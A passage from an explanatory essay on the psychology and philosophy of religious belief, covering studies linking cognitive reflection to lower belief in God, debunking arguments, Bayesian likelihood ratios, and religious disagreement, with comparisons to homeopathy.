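0.13² = 0.0169, or 1.7%

If two students were chosen at random, the more reflective one would have the weaker belief in God about 54 times in 100. In the same data, each correct answer was associated with a belief score 3.8 points lower on the 100-point scale, so students who got all three right averaged about 11 points lower than students who got none right. This difference is real but far too small to explain why some students are atheists and others are devout.

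A three-question test is a crude measure, and crude measures weaken correlations. Byrd and colleagues estimated the reliability of the original test at 0.63. If the same figure applied to the students, and the question about God had no error at all, the corrected correlation would be:

0.13 ÷ √(0.63 × 1) ≈ 0.16

That is still less than 3% of the variation. Better measures make a bigger difference. Using seven puzzles and six questions about the supernatural, Stagnaro and colleagues found a correlation of −0.29 among the British adults, which accounts for about 8% of the variation.

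### People who leave a religion

Most studies compare believers with non-believers at one moment. Byrd and colleagues also asked people which religion they grew up in and which they had now, to see who had changed. In the largest of these surveys, 5,086 people from around the world answered three puzzles, and about a fifth had left a childhood religion.

Each additional correct answer multiplied the odds of having left their religion by 1.33. If 15% of people with no correct answers had left, about 19% of those with one correct answer would have left, 24% of those with two and 29% of those with three. The pattern also appeared in two smaller surveys of British and American adults. Converts to a religion were no more or less reflective than other people.

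This could explain why atheists score higher on average. Byrd and colleagues recalculated the correlation between test scores and religiosity without the people who had left a religion. After they adjusted for education, numeracy, politics and other differences, the correlation was −0.06 in the whole sample and a statistically insignificant −0.03 without the leavers. They concluded that people who have left a religion largely account for the link. But the plausible range around −0.03 ran from −0.10 to 0.05, which includes −0.06, so the drop may be chance.

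The surveys do not establish that reflection made people leave religion. Participants took the test years after leaving, and leaving may have changed how they think. In an analysis by Stagnaro and Pennycook that Byrd and colleagues mention, atheists who had left a religion were the most reflective group, but both converts and leavers who had changed most of their beliefs were more reflective than believers who had never changed. Reflection may therefore partly be linked to changing one's mind, whether toward or away from religion.

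Many reflective people keep their religion, though some may hold it differently. Acera Martini and Freidin (2020), in *An analytic cognitive style negatively predicts a more literal*, found that reflective people were less inclined to literal faith but no less inclined to symbolic faith. A reflective Christian might stop believing that Jonah lived inside a fish but still find truth in the story.

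### Is the test measuring arithmetic?

Because the CRT also requires arithmetic, its link with lower belief may come from numeracy rather than from a habit of stopping to check one's answers. Pennycook and colleagues tested numeracy and vocabulary separately. When they analysed both together with reflection, reflection had a weight of −0.24 in predicting belief, vocabulary −0.07 and numeracy close to zero.

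Byrd and colleagues had less reassuring results. They used some puzzles that need little arithmetic. One asks what place you are in after you overtake the runner in third place. The answer is third, though second is tempting. Some people answer correctly without reflecting, so the researchers also asked those who avoided the tempting answer whether they had considered it. In the largest survey, all correct answers taken together had a correlation of −0.13 with religiosity. The correlation was only −0.05 for correct answers that people reported reaching by considering and rejecting the tempting one, and it was no longer detectable once the researchers allowed for other differences.

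If reflection itself lowered belief, we would expect those answers to predict belief best. But people may not remember accurately what crossed their minds, and on average they gave fewer than one such answer out of three, so this measure is cruder than the test it was meant to improve. Controlling for politics may also remove part of a real effect, if losing one's religion makes a person more liberal.

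### Defending one's side, or questioning the majority

Reflective people might use their reasoning ability to defend what their group believes, as Dan Kahan argued about gun control. If so, reflection should strengthen belief in God among people whose identity includes religion. Baimel and colleagues tested this with 5,284 Canadians, Americans and Indians in *How is analytical thinking related to religious belief?* They used politics as a sign of identity, because religion is associated with conservatism in North America. If people mainly use reflection to defend their side, reflective conservatives should believe in God more than unreflective conservatives do, and reflective liberals should believe less than unreflective liberals do.

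Reflective liberals did believe less. Among conservatives the link was weaker but rarely reversed. Politics and test scores together predicted belief better than scores alone. Group loyalty may therefore weaken the effect of reflection without reversing it. *Cognitive Reflection and Religious Belief* (2025) tested this more directly by comparing 580 believers with 594 non-believers. Higher scores went with less belief in God in both groups, which is not what we would expect if believers used reflection to defend their faith.

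Gervais and colleagues had suggested another interpretation in their study of 13 countries. Reflective people may question whatever is normal where they live, which would make them less religious in Texas and more religious in secular Prague. The British reversal fitted this idea but disappeared in the larger British sample. Baimel and colleagues tested the idea with karma, a normal belief in India and an unusual one in North America. If the idea were right, reflective North Americans would be more open to karma than their neighbours, but they were less open to it, and so were reflective Indians.

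Stagnaro and Pennycook's study found no link between reflective thinking and belief in God in three countries, which are also among the most religious. If reflective thinking lowers belief through a habit of questioning the majority, the effect should have been strongest there. A simpler explanation for the missing link is that when nearly everyone reports very strong belief, there is little variation for any test to predict.

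### A year in Poland

Poland is a good place to study these questions because it has the largest gap in religious belief between young and old of any country Pew surveyed, according to Explaining Atheism's *The origins of disbelief among Polish younger and older adults*. *(Dis)Belief in God Among Younger and Older Poles* compared adults under 40 with older ones, first in a sample of 1,066 and then in two nationally representative samples totalling 1,725. Younger Poles were more reflective and believed less. In the representative samples, reflection and a less devout upbringing each predicted disbelief. The link between reflection and disbelief was not significantly stronger among people with a less devout upbringing, although Gervais had found that pattern in the United States.

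The researchers also surveyed people again after 6 and 12 months. Suppose Anna usually gets two puzzles right and rates her belief at 30, while Piotr usually gets none right and rates his at 80. Differences like this produce a correlation between reflection and belief in every survey, even if nobody changes. If reflection lowers belief, Anna's belief should fall below her own usual level after a survey in which she was more reflective than usual. The researchers found no reliable effect of this kind, and no reliable effect of changes in belief on later reflection.

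This is the strongest evidence that the correlation reflects a lasting difference between people. It counts against the idea that adults become less religious from month to month as they reflect more. But few adults change their religion in a given year, and a short test measures small changes in reflection poorly. The study also cannot show what created the difference between Anna and Piotr. If reflection matters most at 15, when many people first question what their parents taught them, researchers would have to follow teenagers for several years to see its effect.

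### Karma, witchcraft and alternative medicine

Pennycook's team found in 2012 that people who scored high on tests of reflective thinking believed less in the paranormal as well as in God. Baimel and colleagues found that reflective people also believed less in karma and witchcraft, in India as well as in North America, although the link with witchcraft was weaker or even reversed among some conservatives. Reflective people therefore seem to accept fewer supernatural claims of many kinds, which fits Pennycook's view that religion is not a special case.

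In 2015 Pennycook and others asked people how profound they found sentences that a computer had assembled from impressive words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Those who found them profound tended to be less reflective and to trust alternative medicine more. The study measured trust in alternative treatments generally, so it is indirect evidence about particular remedies. It also seems at odds with the finding that American graduates use complementary medicine more than other people do. Graduates' higher incomes may be part of the reason. Graduates who can spot the trick in a puzzle, because they expect one, may also see no reason to question the claims made for a remedy in a pharmacy.

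## What an explanation of a belief says about its truth

Suppose psychologists could fully explain why a woman believes in God. Her parents prayed daily, she readily sees intentions behind events, and she seldom questions her first answers. Philosophers broadly agree that this explanation would not show her belief to be false, but they disagree about whether it would leave her without a good reason to hold it.

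### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief as false merely because of where it came from. A boy who learns from a misheard cartoon that Paris is the capital of France has a poor source, but his belief is still true.

When the philosopher Kelly James Clark was a student, one of his professors dismissed Christianity because, he said, the apostle Paul's vision of Jesus was an epileptic seizure. In *God and the Brain*, Clark (2019) calls this playing the "You just believe that because" card. Sigmund Freud did the same when he argued that people feel helpless in an uncaring universe and so invent a fatherly God. In the book's foreword, Justin Barrett distinguishes the causes of a belief from the reasons for it. A cook's reason for thinking there are enough potatoes is that she counted them, but her belief also has causes, such as light entering her eyes.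 Every belief, true or false, has causes, so finding a belief's causes is not enough to refute it.

The origin of a belief can give a reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Approaches to Religion* compares two fans of the singer Taylor Swift. A hypnotist has made Sara and thousands of others believe that Swift likes them. Anahita believes that she is looking at Swift because she is at the concert and can see the stage. Learning how human eyesight evolved would give Anahita no reason to doubt what she sees. But once Sara finds out about the hypnotist, she should stop trusting her belief, because she no longer has a reason to think that Swift likes her, even though Swift might.

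### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that believers are in Sara's position. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out its general form, which others have applied to religion:

1. A certain process explains why people believe in gods.
2. That process would have led them to believe whether or not any gods existed.
3. So the fact that the process led them to believe gives them no justification for believing.

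The conclusion is about people's grounds for believing, not about whether gods exist, so the argument avoids the genetic fallacy.

In *Debunking Arguments against Theistic Belief*, Van Eyghen illustrates the second step with two beliefs. He believes his office door is open, and if it were shut, he would see that and believe otherwise. Many parents believe their child is the cleverest in the class, and most would still believe it if it were false. Debunkers think belief in gods is like the parents' belief.

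Wilkins and Griffiths defend this comparison in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*. The by-product account does not depend on whether the gods are real, and neither do theories that religion spread because it bound groups together. If any of these theories is right and complete, people would worship gods even if there were none.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. We need to compare how probable widespread belief is in two cases:

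likelihood ratio = P(people believe | a god exists) ÷ P(people believe | no god exists)

The ratio tells us how far people's belief should change the odds that a god exists. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30% gives odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If people would believe equally often whether or not the belief is true, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.43. Similarly, if a faulty smoke alarm rings at seven every morning, the ringing is no evidence for or against a fire.

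A believer may still have to lower her confidence if she had been counting other people's belief as evidence. Suppose Maria would put the probability that God exists at 30% without that evidence, but assumes that widespread belief is four times as likely if God exists as if God doesn't. Her odds are then 0.43 × 4, or about 1.71, a probability of 63%. If a debunker convinces her that widespread belief is equally likely either way, she should return to 30%. The debunker has removed some of her evidence for God without giving her any evidence against.

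Now suppose that Maria also has a separate argument for God, based on evidence that really is five times as likely if God exists as if he does not. Her odds become 0.43 × 5, or about 2.14, which is a probability of 68%. Explaining why most people believe does not affect this argument. Wilkins and Griffiths agree, writing that "debunking is not disproving" and that independent reasons for belief keep their force.

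### Is the ratio really 1?

Some philosophers argue that the ratio is above 1. Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, borrows the example that if 90% of your neighbours have put their recycling bins out, you have good evidence that the collection is today. He estimates that about 90% of people believe in a "High God", a supreme being who created or governs everything, and argues that such widespread belief would be more surprising if nothing supernatural existed.

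Widespread belief is stronger evidence when people reached the belief independently, as Braddock acknowledges. If one neighbour misread the calendar and the rest copied him, a whole street of bins is little more evidence that it is collection day than one bin would be. Most believers learned their religion from parents and neighbours, so the evidence is much weaker than the number of believers suggests.

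Others think the facts about belief are evidence against God. Jason Marsh argues that early humans had no idea of a supreme God and knew only of limited, sometimes unkind spirits. That is unsurprising if there is no God, but surprising if a loving God wanted a relationship with them. Penner (2018), in *Cognitive Science of Religion, Atheism, and Theism*, compares this to judging a city planner's claim to value parks when she has built hardly any. He replies that the argument depends on further assumptions. If people live on after death, early humans could have come to know God then. God might also have had a relationship with people whose ideas about him were wrong.

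Penner concludes that nobody can show, without assuming the answer, that the psychological findings are less likely if God exists. The same difficulty affects Braddock's claim that widespread belief is more likely if God exists. It also affects the debunker's claim that widespread belief is exactly as likely either way, which assumes that a god would make no difference to what people believe. Most of the dispute is about what a god would do, and psychology cannot settle that.

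### Could a god work through ordinary psychology?

Many religious philosophers accept the psychological explanations and attribute the processes they describe to God. Barrett and Church (2013), in *Should CSR Give Atheists Epistemic Assurance?*, suggest that a believer can think human minds incline towards belief because a creator wanted them to. If so, the process does depend on whether there is a god, and the second step of the debunking argument fails. Braddock adds that it is hard to call these mental abilities unreliable about God without first assuming there is no God.

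Michael Murray's reply is bolder. He thinks that without God there would be no universe, and so nobody to believe anything. But this will not persuade anyone who doubts that the universe needs a creator.

Debunkers can answer that a supernatural explanation may be possible but far-fetched. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines a statue of the Virgin Mary that seems to weep, until somebody discovers that the tears are bat urine. God could have guided the bats to that spot, but once we know about the bats, we have no reason to think so. Van Inwagen does not think that current psychological theories of religion undermine belief in this way. His example suggests that whether an explanation undermines a belief may depend on the believer's reasons. Someone who believes in God only because she once felt a presence in a dark wood is like a churchgoer who believed in the miracle only because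 of the tears. If she also has other reasons, an explanation of the feeling does not weaken them.

### The same abilities and other people's minds

Barrett and Church also argue that atheists who accept the debunking argument undermine their own beliefs. People use the same mental abilities to think about gods and to work out what their friends think and feel. If most people form false beliefs about gods by using those abilities, atheists need some reason to trust them about friends. And if evolution can leave most people with lasting false beliefs, atheists also need some grounds for trusting the reasoning that led them to atheism.

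Wilkins and Griffiths answer that evolution favours accurate beliefs about everyday things. An animal that is wrong about where a cliff ends can fall off it. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its oxygen, and it is hard to see what would justify using so much if not getting facts right. Mental shortcuts cause some errors, as when a bird mistakes a harmless bird for a hawk and flees, but they also help it spot real hawks in time. Scientists test their theories with the same everyday abilities, so the argument also supports trusting science.

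Wilkins and Griffiths call this link between truth and survival a "Milvian bridge", after the battle of 312 that the emperor Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. They find no such link for religion. They remark that no serious theologian would decide which of two religions is true by counting how many children their followers raise.

Barrett and Church reply that a false alarm is an occasional mistake by a generally accurate system, whereas atheists think people are wrong about gods every time. But an ability can be reliable in one setting and always wrong in another. A straight stick half under water always looks bent, and we still trust our eyes because we can pull the stick out and check. We can also check our beliefs about friends, who answer questions and correct us. A believer may say that God answers too, but other people cannot confirm the answer as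 easily.

Both sides of this exchange assume that psychologists have found the process behind religious belief. But experiments have given little support to the oversensitive agency detector, on which many debunking arguments rely. A debunker can cite better-supported causes, such as upbringing, but must then show that the people who passed the belief on had no good reason for it.

### Atheism has causes too

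Barrett and Church compare the atheist to a designated driver in a nightclub who, unlike all his friends, finds nobody there attractive. He feels reassured when he remembers that they have been drinking and he has had only cranberry juice. But that does not prove that he sees accurately, since cranberry juice might make people look worse than they are.

Atheism has known causes too. In the American survey by Gervais and colleagues, people who had seen few religious acts as children were more likely to disbelieve. Seeing few such acts has no obvious connection with whether God exists, so the debunking argument applies equally to a man who is an atheist only because his parents were. A consistent debunker can accept that he and a woman who merely inherited her faith both need evidence for their views.

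Stepanenko argues in *The Epistemic Parity of Religious-Apologetic and Religion-Debunking Responses* (2021) that debunkers rely on three assumptions: that minds evolved by natural selection, that unconscious mechanisms shape belief, and that nothing supernatural exists. Many religious people accept the first two, he argues, so only the third threatens their faith, and it is not a discovery of psychology. He is right about arguments that treat every experience of a god as a false alarm. His argument is less convincing against someone who merely points out that widespread belief is weak evidence, because that requires no view about whether the supernatural exists.

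### Disagreement among religions

Religious disagreement gives debunkers an argument that does not assume atheism. Braddock, who now defends widespread belief as evidence, proposed a version in 2016. The same mental tendencies have led some people to believe in one god and others in many. These beliefs conflict, so many must be false whoever is right, and a monotheist has to accept that the tendencies have usually misled people.

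Suppose 1,000 people form their beliefs in this way and divide equally among four religions that contradict one another. At most 250 of them can be right, so each should think that the process alone gives her at most a one-in-four chance of having a true religion. Anyone who trusts her own belief needs a reason that the 750 people in the other religions lack.

Penner replies that false beliefs can be close to the truth or imply something true. If you find a candle burning and wrongly conclude that Bob lit it, you are still right that somebody is in the house. Similarly, a monotheist may think that people who worship many gods are right that something divine exists. Braddock's case for a High God also relies on what religions have in common. Appealing to shared beliefs defends a vague belief in the supernatural better than it defends the doctrines that divide Christians from Muslims. It also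 gives no independent reason to think the shared beliefs are true, since people might share a mistake.

Van Eyghen describes another reply, which treats culture as part of the process that forms religious beliefs. People raised in monotheistic and polytheistic cultures would then form their beliefs by different processes, which we should judge separately. But members of every religion could say the same, and someone would still have to show which culture's process is reliable. Penner adds that the argument from disagreement could support agnosticism at most, not atheism.

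A believer can avoid the problem by giving independent reasons for the belief. Jonathan Jong and Aku Visala mention the argument that the constants of physics are so precisely suited to life that a god must have set them. Van Eyghen points out that most believers have not studied such arguments, though many rely on scripture or on people they trust. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt question whether the arguments are independent, since people's tendency to see purposes in nature may make an argument from design seem convincing. That is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it doesn't show a mistake in it.

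### Why homeopathy is different

For homeopathy, the corresponding ratio is much easier to estimate. Suppose that 90% of colds clear up within ten days without treatment, and that a remedy that really worked would raise this to 95%. The recovery of someone who took the remedy then has a likelihood ratio of:

0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

When someone recovers from a cold after taking a remedy, her recovery is almost no evidence that the remedy works. We know this because many people leave their colds untreated, so we can see how often they recover anyway. We can't make the same comparison for belief in a god, because nobody can observe a world known to have no god and count the believers in it.

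The controlled trials and the chemistry of the highest dilutions already show that homeopathic remedies have no more than a placebo effect, so the case against homeopathy does not depend on this calculation either. The causal illusion explains how sensible people came to believe otherwise.

Evidence can also show that some religious claims are false. Geologists have shown that the Earth is far older than 10,000 years, so a psychologist can reasonably ask why some people still deny it. The claim that God loves everyone is different because people do not agree on what would count as a test.

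Penner explains that such tests are hard to design because they depend on assumptions about what a god would do, which are usually as disputed as the god's existence. If patients whom strangers prayed for recovered no faster than others, a critic might count that against a god who heals, but a believer might answer that God does not grant requests made for an experiment. Physicists also needed many assumptions to test for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but those assumptions were better established than the particle.

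If no observation could count against a belief, that does not make it more likely to be true, because no observation could count in its favour either. Sceptics can still argue that the amount of suffering in the world makes a loving God unlikely, or that people should not accept a claim without good evidence. Believers can point to religious experience or to the existence of the universe. If the sceptics' arguments succeed, biases may help explain why so many people were wrong, but they cannot replace those arguments.

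### Misusing a list of biases

A sceptic who knows the list of biases can apply it to anything a believer tells him. He can blame my-side bias when she describes an answered prayer, and agency detection when she senses God in a storm. He assumes from the start that she is wrong and never has to examine her reasons. He could describe many true beliefs in the same way. A woman who thinks smoking causes cancer may have heard it from her parents, and she may remember the smokers who died young and forget those who reached 90.

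Believers can also argue from the cause of a belief to its truth or falsity. They may say that an atheist rejects God because he resents authority, or that he reasons too coldly to notice what other people feel. Some treat the finding that religious ideas come easily to people as proof that God planted them. A homeopath may accuse researchers of bias against alternative medicine, and some may well be biased. But their bias would not explain why the "memory of water" effect disappeared when Benveniste's own staff did not know which tubes they were counting.

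People notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, so each side is likely to find it convincing when the other's beliefs are attributed to bias. Barrett warns against assuming that people who disagree with us have been careless, and against concluding from all the disagreement that no belief is better founded than any other.

Knowing about a bias is useful when it suggests something to check. A man who thinks God finds him parking spaces when he prays can record for two months whether he finds one, both on days when he prays and on days when he doesn't. If he finds a space equally often on both, he has lost one reason for believing in God, and he can ask how much he had been relying on it.
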